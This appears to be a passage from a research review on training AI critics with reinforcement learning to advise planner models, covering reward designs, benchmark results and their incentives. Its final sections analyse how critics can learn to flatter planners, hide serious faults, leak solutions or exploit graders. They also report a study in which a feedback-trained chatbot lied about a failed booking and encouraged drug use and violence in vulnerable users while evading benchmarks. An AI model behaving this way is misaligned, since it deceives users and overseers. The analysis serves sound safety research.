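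The trained critic also helped a stronger planner. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, the pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one critique and 25.45% after five. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own critiques. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score only from 32.32% to 33.39%, while the untrained critic raised it to 35.36%.

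As a side effect, the share of programs that ran out of time on LiveCodeBench with the original planner rose from 10.54% to 16.61%, although more programs passed overall. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions that take longer to run.

### When the critic can't tell right from wrong

Xi and colleagues, a different group from Xie's, studied the tension between fixing and spoiling directly. They trained critics on grade-school word problems and compared three indirect rewards, which depend only on whether the planner's first and second answers are correct:

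| First answer → second answer | r_refine | r_Δ | r_correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards are the familiar ones for correctness and improvement. The third, r_correction, mainly rewards turning a wrong answer into a right one.

Critics trained with r_refine or r_Δ became conservative. They learned to protect right answers by encouraging the planner to keep whatever it had written, so many wrong answers stayed wrong. Critics trained with r_correction became aggressive. They helped the planner fix more wrong answers but still led it to change right answers to wrong ones. Final accuracy was disappointing in both cases.

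Xi and colleagues trace both failures to the three rewards, none of which trained the critic to judge the first answer. As training went on, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. They suggest that this happens because the rewards depend only on the planner's answers and not on the critic's verdict.

A small calculation shows how poor judgement can produce both behaviours. Suppose the critic thinks that an answer is right with probability p. If it approves, the planner keeps the answer. If it objects, the planner spoils a right answer with probability s and fixes a wrong one with probability f. Under r_refine or r_Δ, objecting pays better than approving only if

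$$(1-p)\,f > p\,s$$

Under r_correction, a right answer is worth only a fifth as much, so objecting pays if

$$(1-p)\,f > 0.2\,p\,s$$

If p = 0.8, s = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the left side is 0.06. The right side is 0.08 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, so the first critic should approve and the second should object. Objecting lowers the expected accuracy from 80% to 78%, but it still earns more than approving under r_correction.

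If most answers are right and the conservative critic can't tell which are wrong, approving everything is a good policy and earns a decent reward without any skill. The two conditions lead to the same decision once the critic has good judgement. With the same s and f, a critic that estimates p at 0.05 should object under all three rewards, and one that estimates it at 0.98 should approve under all three.

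Whether r_correction differs in effect from r_refine also depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, the two would have the same effect when every critique in a group addresses the same first answer, because the factor of 0.2 shrinks every reward in the group equally and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Xi and colleagues use a related method, RLOO, which subtracts an average but skips that division, so the factor still has an effect.

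### Judging first, advising second

Xi and colleagues' remedy is to teach judgement separately. In the first stage, the critic earns only the direct reward, r_dis, which is 1 when its verdict on the planner's answer matches the answer key. The planner doesn't revise anything at this stage. In the second stage it does, and the critic's objective becomes

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}$$

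The KL term measures how far the critic's writing has moved from that of the stage-one critic, so the last two terms both keep it from losing its judgement while it learns to give useful advice. (The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix.)

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results with 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Critic | Planner's accuracy after revision | Critic's verdicts that were correct |
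|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 71.42% |
| Two stages | 58.40% | 85.20% |

The gains vary a lot with the task. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 75.66% to 87.72%, but on multiple-choice algebra questions it rose only from 63.39% to 65.75%.

Xi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using a smaller model that reached 48.6% on MATH with both stages. It reached 47.6% without the first stage, 45.9% without the second, and 47.3% without the two second-stage terms that preserve judgement. These differences are small and have no error bars, so the order of the variants is less certain than the overall gain. Replacing r_refine in the second stage with r_Δ or r_correction gave 48.2% and 47.7%, respectively. That fits the calculation above, according to which the choice among the three rewards should matter little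 to a critic that already identifies which answers are wrong.

Other groups reached similar designs. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic of mathematical solutions for both correct verdicts and successful revisions. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, adds a reward for well-judged scores. It treats advice that brings no visible improvement as neutral, so that the critic doesn't learn to give generic advice. *ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on the transition from the first answer to the second, with a separate value for each of the four possible transitions.

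Xi and colleagues also tried using the answer key to train the planner directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the planner reached 49.78% on MATH, well short of the 58.40% reached with a trained critic. SCoRe, a method that trains the planner to correct itself, reached 56.52%, so the case for a separate critic is fairly modest on accuracy alone. But a separate critic can also advise planners that nobody can retrain.

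The benefit is smaller with much stronger planners. With critiques from the 7-billion-parameter critic, a 72-billion-parameter planner's accuracy rose from 79.14% to 80.34% on 500 of the MATH problems and from 21.38% to 23.50% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that the critic was not trained on.

In that last test, the planner was right 21.38% of the time, so a critic that called every answer correct would also be right 21.38% of the time. The three rival critics' verdicts were right 23.00%, 21.38% and 21.13% of the time. Xi and colleagues don't report how often each critic approved an answer, but these scores are what one would expect if the three approved nearly everything. The two-stage critic scored 46.63%, so it was still wrong about more than half of the answers.

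### Whether the critique did the work

A related test on TheoremQA used a different planner, trained for long chains of reasoning, which got 21.63% of the answers right on its own. The rival critics again scored between 21% and 24%, yet the planner's accuracy rose by 7.4 to 8.1 points when it revised with their advice. The two-stage critic was right about twice as often but raised accuracy only slightly more, by 8.75 points. If the rivals really did approve nearly everything, most of that improvement came from giving the planner a second attempt.

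A better revision doesn't show that the critique was good. A critique can also name a real fault and go unrewarded because the planner can't repair it. Comparing several critiques of the same answer helps only in part, because with one revision per critique, a vague remark still gets the credit whenever the planner happens to revise well. This mainly makes the reward noisier. But a remark such as "add more detail" may raise the score of almost any draft, and training will then favour it consistently.

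The severity of the problem depends on the task. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and asked it to grade 600 critiques that had turned wrong mathematical answers into right ones. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality. On a simulated shopping site, *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that a second try without a critique added 0.23 points late in training, while a revision guided by the critic added 7.54.

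A second attempt is worth much more when a judge model compares two pieces of text and there is no answer key. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, provide a striking figure. Their method, RCO, has the planner write five revisions for each critique. A judge model compares each revision with the original answer, in both orders, and gives 1 point if the revision is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. The average is the critique's utility, CU. Five revisions make this less a matter of luck than one would. Training then aims at the distribution

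$$p^*(c) \propto p(c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{CU}(c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p(c) is the probability that the critic would have written critique c before training. With β = 0.5, for instance, a critique with a utility of 0.9 gains a factor of 2.7 over one with a utility of 0.4.

Across five kinds of task, an untrained critic had an average utility of 75.8 out of 100, and RCO raised this to 84.3. But when the planners revised their answers without any critique, the revisions already scored 72.6. The untrained critic added only 3.2 points, so its score of 75.8 is misleading without that baseline.

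Yu and colleagues also trained a critic on critiques that a judge model preferred, without using the revisions. Its utility fell to 72.9. People who compared its critiques with those of the RCO critic chose RCO's in 38.0% of cases and the other critic's in 29.5%. The gap was wider when they compared the revised answers, with RCO's chosen in 47.5% of cases and the other critic's in 27.0%. Critics trained on preferred critiques tended to analyse errors at length and then give vague suggestions.

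A critic can also raise the score by solving the problem and handing over the answer. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found that models acting as teachers leak answers more often when they have seen the correct answer or solution. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors by reinforcement learning, uses a judge to reject any exchange where the tutor gives away the solution. Asking the student what they get when they factor out x counts as giving it away, because the question contains the key step. A leaked answer is fine for someone who just wants a working program, but it is a problem when the critic is meant to supervise a stronger planner, because the critic's own answer will often be worse than the planner's.

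### Scoring the critique and the revision together

One way to assign credit better is to judge the critique as well as the result. Jin and colleagues, whose weak critics advise a stronger planner, keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a second check for relevance and usefulness. Kim and colleagues build this idea into their reward, TAISCORE, for creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key.

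A judge model reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision. It first gives four diagnostic scores:

- **Validity.** Is the critique faithful to the draft, specific, important and possible to act on?
- **Adherence.** Did the planner follow it?
- **Targeted improvement.** Is the revision better in the respect that the critique was about?
- **Faithfulness.** Do the critique and the revision still fit the original instruction?

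The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score becomes the critic's reward. It isn't an average of the other four scores, which are there to make the judge reason in writing before it decides. The judge's prompt calls for low scores when the critique is vague or when the revision improves for reasons unrelated to the critique.

The judge can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues had a model from another company score 800 of the same revisions. Where neither judge scored a tie, the two agreed on which of two critiques was better 77.9% of the time. This rules out a reward peculiar to one model, but two language models can easily have the same biases.

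Kim and colleagues' test of whether the critiques helped is better than most. They took drafts by an 8-billion-parameter planner with an average score of 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark that a model grades. The same planner revised the same drafts each time, and only the feedback changed:

| Feedback given to the planner | Change from 72.33 |
|---|---|
| A critique written for a different draft | +0.55 |
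| No critique, just a request to improve | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every draft | +1.01 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
| 8-billion critic rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 |
| 8-billion critic rewarded for outcome gain | +2.11 |
| 8-billion critic rewarded with TAISCORE | +2.78 |

The planner gains 0.97 points without any critique, about a third of its gain with the best critic. When it is given a critique that the same critic wrote for a different draft, it gains less than with no critique, even though the critique sounds just as expert. So the critic's advantage depends on its comments fitting the draft being revised.

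The critic rewarded for outcome gain adds 1.14 points over a revision made without a critique, and the TAISCORE critic adds 1.81. Some of the gap may be due to ties in the outcome reward rather than to better credit assignment by TAISCORE. The outcome reward had only three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, and each draft received only four critiques. If the judge rates all four revisions better than the draft, they all get 1 and the critic learns nothing from them. A score from 1 to 10 produces fewer ties, so an outcome reward with ten levels would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also tested the effect of attaching comments to the wrong draft only for TAISCORE, so we don't know how the outcome-rewarded critic's comments would do under that control.

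### Fitting the critic to the planner

One planner may be able to follow advice that another can't. Kim and colleagues give the example of a martial-arts story about calligraphy. An 8-billion-parameter critic asked for a former rival and a bigger role for the mentor. The planner made these changes, and a judge gave it 8.75 out of 10 for following the critique. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge rated this critique higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but the planner used only a few isolated ideas from it and scored 3.50 for following it. The researchers chose this case as an illustration and don't claim that smaller critics are better in general.

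To test whether a critic should train with the planner it will advise, researchers trained three critics from the same starting point, each with a different planner. They then used each critic to improve the same planner, Qwen3-8B, which was one of the three. The planner revised its drafts with the critic's help, and a judge that didn't see the critiques picked out the revisions that were better than the drafts. The researchers then trained the planner to write more like those revisions from the start.

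| Planner with which the critic trained | Target planner's final score |
|---|---|
| (No training for the target planner) | 72.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, the target itself | 75.96 |

The matched critic did best, as predicted. However, the target was also the largest of the three planners, so the same ranking would appear if critics learn more from working with a more capable planner. Repeating the test with the smallest planner as the target would distinguish between the two explanations.

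The choice of reward also matters less after further training. Planners that learned from the outcome-rewarded critic ended at 75.63, 0.33 below those that learned from the TAISCORE critic. A small gap is to be expected, because the filter discards revisions that aren't improvements, which removes much of the harm a worse critic does. The gap was wider on another benchmark's creative writing tasks, 45.14 against 53.78.

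A planner that learns from its revisions stops making the mistakes that the critic learned to spot. Kim and colleagues therefore co-trained the two in three rounds. In each round, the critic trained with the current planner, and then the planner trained on revisions made with the updated critic. With the same total amount of training data, the final score rose from 75.96 to 76.72. Three human readers also compared the results on 50 writing tasks without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the co-trained planner's text in 36 cases and the other text in 5. The human votes are reassuring because a model judge supplied the reward and chose the planner's training examples.

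TAISCORE has its own weakness. Because part of the score depends on whether the planner follows the critique, the critic can raise its adherence score by asking for changes the planner would readily make anyway, and by leaving out a problem that would take a major rewrite to fix. The judge is supposed to penalise trivial criticism, and Kim and colleagues recognise that advice can be easy to follow and lead only to superficial edits. But a request for a new rival character, though substantial and specific, may still be the wrong request for a story whose ending doesn't work.

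The study did not test for this, and the benchmark scores can't show whether it happens, because many small improvements can raise an average while the most serious faults remain. A direct test would be to plant two flaws in each draft, a serious one that is hard to repair and a minor one that is easy to repair, and count how often the critic mentions each before and after training.

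## Critics paid when an agent completes its task

A critic can raise its reward by requesting easy changes if that reward depends partly on how closely the planner follows its advice. When the reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeds, an easy change that leaves the real fault in place earns the critic nothing. This setting is also the closest to criticising a plan in the ordinary sense. The planner is an agent, a model that searches, clicks or runs commands over many steps and sees the effect of each step before choosing the next.

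*Retroformer* (2023), an early version of the idea, used reinforcement learning to train a small critic. The critic wrote reflections for a larger planner, whose weights stayed fixed, to read before trying again. More recent critics step in during the attempt, when a mistake may still be fixable.

### Asking for a review

The clearest example is Caddie, a method by Polezhaev and colleagues, who trained separate critics for three settings. Two settings use MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. In one, the planner searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. The third is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. The planner and the critic both start as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

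In the main tests, the planner decides when to consult the critic, up to three times per task. In ALFWorld, a review doesn't count toward the planner's limit of 50 actions. The request is an empty tag, so the planner can't ask a specific question. The ALFWorld critic reads the task, the actions so far, the latest observation, the available actions and any earlier reviews. It replies with a diagnosis and advice on the next steps, which the planner can ignore.

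In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offered frontier models a critic as an optional tool, but the models rarely used it. For coding tasks, the critic instead gave advice every five steps. Caddie's prompt pushes the planner to ask for reviews, describing them as "part of the normal workflow, not a last resort".

A fixed schedule can also put a review at the wrong step, and the timing matters a lot. In one MuSiQue test with a single review, the planner succeeded 17.75% of the time when the review came at step three and 30.88% when it came at step four. On airline customer-service tasks, a review at step two could stop the planner from pursuing a wrong database entry, but a review at step three sometimes came too late.

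### Crediting advice given midway

A long task produces one result at the end, and many things besides the advice contribute to it. Caddie's training isolates the effect of the advice by branching:

1. The planner works alone up to a randomly chosen step, no later than the tenth.
2. The critic writes sixteen critiques of this unfinished attempt.
3. For each critique, the planner continues from exactly the same point to the end of the task.
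4. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and a variant of GRPO updates the critic.

All sixteen continuations share the same history, so differences between them cannot come from an easy task or a good start. They can still come from luck after the branch, for example if the planner happens to run a good search six steps later.

Asawa and colleagues train a coding critic without branching. The critic gives several pieces of advice during a run, and one reward covers all of them. If the second piece made the run succeed and the fourth nearly made it fail, training makes both more likely. These errors average out over many runs, but they make the reward noisier.

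Branching requires the software to restore the same situation sixteen times. For searches in a fixed collection, replaying the earlier steps is often enough. A programming task may require saved copies of files and running processes, and situations involving tools that interact with outside services are even harder to restore.

### What the training added

The table shows how often the Qwen3-4B planner succeeded with different critics.

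| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Untrained Kimi K3, a much larger model | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

With supplied passages and in ALFWorld, the trained critic more than doubles the success rate, while the same critic before training makes little difference. The gain in these two settings therefore comes from the training rather than from adding a second model. With Wikipedia, the untrained critic already provides about half of the gain, and Caddie's lead over Kimi K3 is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

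Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the planner directly on the questions with supplied passages. Its success rate without a critic was then 49.69%, slightly higher than the original planner's with one. Someone who can retrain the planner may therefore not need a critic to reach this rate. But adding a new critic, trained with the improved planner, raised the rate further, to 63.56%.

The critic also helped planners it had not been trained with. When passages were supplied, it raised the success rates of three larger models by 9 to 13 percentage points. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 38.56% to 51.00% with the small trained critic, but fell to 30.19% when Kimi K3 served as its own critic without training. Transfer was weaker with Wikipedia, where two of the three models gained less than one percentage point.

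The researchers then tried the two MuSiQue critics on web research and customer service, with two planners. Average success rose in eleven of twelve comparisons, though several of the gains were within the noise. In the twelfth, it fell from 48.83% to 44.53%.

On web research, the most useful advice depended on the planner. The small planner tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions about what to search for. A planner with 27 billion parameters tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from being told to answer. These comparisons cover only the cases when the planner chose to ask for advice, so they don't prove that the advice caused the difference.

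### Doing the planner's work

Caddie's prompt forbids the household critic from completing the task or outputting commands, actions or a complete action sequence. The MuSiQue critic is not allowed to answer the question. Such rules exist because an outcome reward is the same whether the critic or the agent did the work.

Suppose a hint from the critic lets the planner succeed with probability h. The critic could instead solve the task itself, correctly with probability q, and the planner would copy its solution. The critic gets more reward on average by giving the solution whenever q > h.

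A mathematics problem contains everything the critic needs to solve it, so q can be high. In Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments with step-by-step mathematics, the critic supplied solutions increasingly often after a few hundred training steps. When the answer depends on pages the planner hasn't opened yet, q is close to zero, so the researchers recommend the method for tasks that require further interaction. In those tasks, q still rises once the planner has opened the pages that contain the evidence.

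Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured how strongly an outcome reward pulls a critic towards handing over the solution. They trained a tutor, in the role of critic, to talk a student model through mathematics problems, and rewarded it for the student's success afterwards. With no other reward, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, compared with 29.3% before training. The researchers then added a penalty:

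$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

Here r_sol is the share of the student's later answers that are correct, r_ped is 1 if all the judge models accept the conversation as good teaching and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

| Tutor | Conversations that gave away the solution | Student's gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
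| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

The strictest tutor in the table still achieved nearly twice the gain of the untrained one. A moderate penalty seems worthwhile, since it removed most of the leaks with a loss of only about five points.

Caddie has a rule in the prompt but no comparable penalty. Its training penalises malformed replies, but Polezhaev and colleagues describe no deduction for naming an action in plain words. In their published examples, the trained critic told the planner which function to call and what values to enter in customer-service tasks, and dictated the title to return for a research question. The reward doesn't discourage such instructions, but training needn't be their cause, since Kimi K3 also named exact function calls without any training as a critic.

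Banning detailed advice can also lower an agent's success rate. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics for coding agents on a stronger model's critiques and a judge's preferences rather than task outcomes. They also had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, advise a 32-billion-parameter planner directly. The planner resolved 8.8% of software issues alone, 26.8% with high-level advice and 40.6% when Opus could also give details.

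Much of the extra gain came from copying, which Gandhi and colleagues call "backseat driving". When the critic gave detailed advice, more than 30% of the lines in the final repair came straight from it in 23 of the 50 issues they examined. With high-level advice, this happened in only one. With a small critic of 8 billion parameters, however, the planner resolved 13.8% of issues after the critic was trained on high-level advice, compared with 12.6% after training on detailed advice. So banning detailed advice gives up a lot of the gain when the critic is the better programmer and apparently none when it is the weaker one, which is the case that matters for scalable oversight.

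### Advising a model that nobody can retrain

Companies offer many of the strongest models only as a paid service, so customers can't change the models' weights. Asawa and colleagues train a small open model as a critic to advise one of these models, the planner. Training needs only the planner's output and a score for it. They estimate that even a small training run with a frontier model as the planner would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars, so they train each critic with a cheap planner and then use it with a stronger one.

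| Task and training planner | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% correct | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% resolved in 19.1 steps | 52.6% in 13.7 steps | 61.2% in 14.4 steps |
| Translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 out of 100 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

Only the software task involves acting over many steps. There the aim was to save steps without losing successes. An unresolved issue earned the critic 0, and a resolved one earned

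$$0.5 + 0.5\cdot\frac{40-\text{steps}}{40}$$

A repair in 10 steps therefore earned 0.875, and one in 30 steps earned 0.625. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives about 0.47 without a critic, 0.44 with the untrained critic and 0.50 with the trained one. So the reward didn't favour the untrained critic, with which the agent saved steps by failing more often.

The critics transferred to stronger planners. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax task rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 cases. Gemini 3 Pro needed 26.3 steps instead of 31.7 for the software issues, a saving of 17%, and resolved about as many. (The abstract reports a saving of 24.6%, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash.) The translation critic, trained with an OpenAI model, also raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku from 40.2 to 45.1.

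A critic transferred to a stronger planner helps less when that planner already has the knowledge the critic gained in training. GPT-5's translation score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8. On competition mathematics, a critic trained with GPT-4o mini did not significantly improve even GPT-4o mini's own performance.

### Advice that goes stale

The planner stays fixed in both Caddie and Asawa and colleagues' method. *No More Stale Feedback* co-trains the two models, as Kim and colleagues did for writing, so that the advice keeps up with the planner's changing mistakes. The method, called ECHO, has four steps:

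1. The planner attempts a task and receives the official score s₀, between 0 and 1.
2. The critic sees the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The planner starts the task again with each critique, and each new attempt receives a score s₁.
4. Training updates the planner on the new scores and the critic on the gains.

The critic's reward for each critique is

$$\ln\frac{1.1-s_0}{1.1-s_1}$$

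A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.05. This is meant to encourage the critic to find the last small faults in a nearly perfect attempt. Under GRPO the first score cancels out, as it did for the simpler improvement reward, but the logarithm still widens the gaps in reward between high-scoring retries.

The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter planner, with the scores on a scale of 100.

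| Training method | Online shopping | ALFWorld | Simulated science experiments | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| With a co-trained critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

Co-training the planner and critic did best on all four tasks and took 11% to 25% more training time than training the planner alone. On two of the tasks, using the frozen critic did worse than using no critic. But this critic was apparently frozen from the start, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its advice became outdated or was never good.

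The change in the critiques is better evidence that the critic has to adapt. On the shopping task, a separate model classified 62% of critiques from early in training as general guidance, but only 9% of those from late in training. The share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

Polezhaev and colleagues' results with an improved planner are a more direct test. With supplied passages, the critic trained with the original planner raised the improved planner's success rate by only 2.00 points, while the new critic raised it by 13.88. The old critic's advice had lost most of its value because the planner had changed. But with Wikipedia, the old critic added 4.75 points and the new one 3.69. The new critic had trained only on supplied passages, so familiarity with the task seems to matter more there than having trained with the current planner.

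### The same task with and without advice

Training on outcomes becomes expensive when every attempt is slow. A financial research agent from the company Samaya AI takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar per question. One pass through 1,819 training questions with eight attempts each would cost roughly $14,500. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) instead uses the outcomes to write training examples.

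The planner first attempts each training question once with each of a few strategies. A stronger model then receives the correct answer, the attempts and their scores, and chooses the advice that would have helped. A small critic learns to produce that advice from the question alone, before the planner begins. The stronger model may choose only from fixed lists, such as a list of general instructions that contain no names, dates or values, to keep the correct answer from leaking into the advice.

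In the paired evaluation, the same planner attempts each question with and without advice, and the method's score is the average difference. On the finance benchmark's public leaderboard, the agent's score rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. With a small open planner, the share of perfect purchases on a simulated shopping site rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

Pairing also makes it possible to count the answers that got worse. On 1,074 questions about databases, accuracy rose from 40.04% to 43.11%, a net gain of 33 questions. But 72 answers went from right to wrong, so about 105 must have gone from wrong to right. The planner often applied an instruction where it didn't fit, for example by changing "CA" to "California" when the database used "CA". Accuracy rose by 5.19 points on simple questions and fell by 4.21 points on the hardest ones.

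The advice did not cause all of these switches, because the planner's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Koyluoglu ran each condition only once. Running the planner twice without advice would show how many answers change anyway.

In a separate run on the finance benchmark, the agent met 53.9% of the essential criteria without advice and 59.9% with the critic's advice. It met 57.9% when given the same fixed instruction for every question, which was to extract figures from the tables in company filings, so two thirds of the gain didn't require a critic that reads the question.

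Koyluoglu also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the stronger model's advice. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the critic had learned to recommend extracting tables for almost every question. A second version fixed this but still did slightly worse than the critic before reinforcement learning, at 58.4% of the essential criteria. In both versions, the reward depended only on the critique, because the agent was never run to see whether the advice helped.

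### What task success leaves out

A critic rewarded for task success doesn't have to say anything true. In one of Polezhaev and colleagues' examples, the planner had to find the title of a research paper and had already found the right one. The critic told it to return that title and asserted that the paper "meets all the criteria". The planner did so and succeeded, as it would have even if the critic had checked none of the criteria. In that case, someone who only wanted the title would be no worse off, but a supervisor who relied on the assertion would have learned nothing from it.

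*No More Stale Feedback* comes closest to testing the content of the advice. A separate model checked whether each retry resolved the problem raised in the critique, and late in training at least 90% of retries did. But the model didn't check whether the problem was real. Neither Polezhaev and colleagues nor Asawa and colleagues reported how often their critics' statements were accurate.

An agent can also succeed in unintended ways. MuSiQue's grader accepts an answer only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word, so a critic can earn reward by teaching the planner to phrase its answers like the reference answers. *No More Stale Feedback* suggests that something similar explains ECHO's fast early progress on search questions, where the grader is sensitive to format.

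Better formatting is harmless, but the same reward would also reinforce advice that exploits a serious mistake in the grader. ECHO's critic couldn't report such a mistake, because its prompt instructs it to treat the official score as "absolutely correct and final".

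## When the critic flatters or misleads the planner

Rewards other than task success can also favour bad advice. Anyone who knows how a critic earns its reward can work out which bad advice would be rewarded, even before training starts.

### Why agreement pays

Economists studied approval reward long before language models existed. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that has to rely on a supervisor's subjective judgement of a worker. The supervisor judges the worker's report mainly by comparing it with their own opinion, so a worker who has some idea of that opinion gains by moving the report towards it. The firm offers performance pay to encourage effort, but the same pay penalises honest disagreement.

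A critic trained to win the planner's approval can learn to repeat the planner's opinion. Suppose the critic has to say whether a plan is sound, and the planner approves of the critique when it matches the planner's own opinion. The critic is right 90% of the time, the planner is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An honest critic then wins approval in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. A critic that repeats the planner's opinion wins approval every time, but its advice is right only 70% of the time, and the planner learns nothing from it. The critic doesn't have to guess the planner's opinion, because it has read the plan and the reasons for it.

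Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to drop performance pay to keep its workers honest. The equivalent for a critic is to prompt it without training it on approval, which loses whatever skill the training would have added.

### Advice that pays without helping

An outcome reward gives a critic no reason to please anyone, but a flawed score can still train it to mislead the planner. The payment-program example showed this for a score that was easy to exploit on every revision. Even a rare mistake in the score can be enough. Suppose honest advice earns 0.7 on every task, and exploiting a mistake in the tests earns 1.0 on 2% of tasks. A critic that exploits the mistake wherever it can raises its average reward from 0.700 to 0.706, a change too small to notice on the training curve. GRPO still reinforces the exploit because it compares critiques of the same plan. On an affected task, the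 exploiting critique gets a positive advantage that isn't reduced by how rare such tasks are. The other 98% of tasks don't discourage the exploit as long as the critic can tell which tasks are affected.

Outcome reward also favours faults that are easy to repair. Suppose the planner can fix a serious fault 20% of the time, for a gain of 0.50, and a minor fault 90% of the time, for a gain of 0.15. Pointing out the serious fault earns 0.10 on average, and pointing out the minor one earns 0.135. For the next draft, the minor fault really is the better thing to mention. But a supervisor who reads the critique never hears about the serious one. (If most answers are already right, the safest advice is to change nothing, and Xi and colleagues' conservative critics learned to give it.)

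Advice can't help unless the planner accepts it, and this can distort the advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about several projects than the person choosing between them. They want the same thing, except that only the chooser benefits if every project is rejected. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the chooser, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when a different one would be better for both.

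If a critic earns reward only when the planner follows its advice and succeeds, it can earn more by recommending a repair the planner is likely to accept than one that would help the planner more. Suppose the planner accepts a familiar repair 90% of the time and an unusual one 60% of the time. Once accepted, the familiar repair works 60% of the time and the unusual one 80%. If the planner rejects the advice, its own revision works 40% of the time. The critic earns an average of 0.54 by recommending the familiar repair and 0.48 by recommending the unusual one, but the planner succeeds 58% of the time after the familiar recommendation and 64% after the unusual one.

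Rewarding improvement has a further weakness if the critic also advises on the first draft, because the critic can earn more by making that draft worse. For example, a planner might write a draft worth 0.5 without advice. Good early advice raises this to 0.7, and a later critique raises it to 0.8, so the critic earns 0.1. Bad early advice lowers the draft to 0.3, and the later critique again raises it to 0.8, so the critic earns 0.5. Subtracting the draft's score no longer cancels out under GRPO, because the drafts within a group now differ.

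This argument rests on the reward rule, and researchers have not observed the problem. The designs in the earlier sections mostly avoid it by comparing critiques of a draft that already exists. Rewarding the final score removes the incentive. Crediting the early advice with its effect on the draft also removes it, because both critics then receive a total reward of 0.3 (0.2 + 0.1 for the helpful one and −0.2 + 0.5 for the other).

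### Manipulation learned from feedback

The best evidence of how training for approval changes a model comes from chatbots, so it applies to critics only by analogy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made well-rated replies more likely.

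In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and some users rated it higher when it supported a harmful wish. It learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

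When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such replies, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The calculation with a rare mistake in the tests showed the same pattern. Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to catch this behaviour. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

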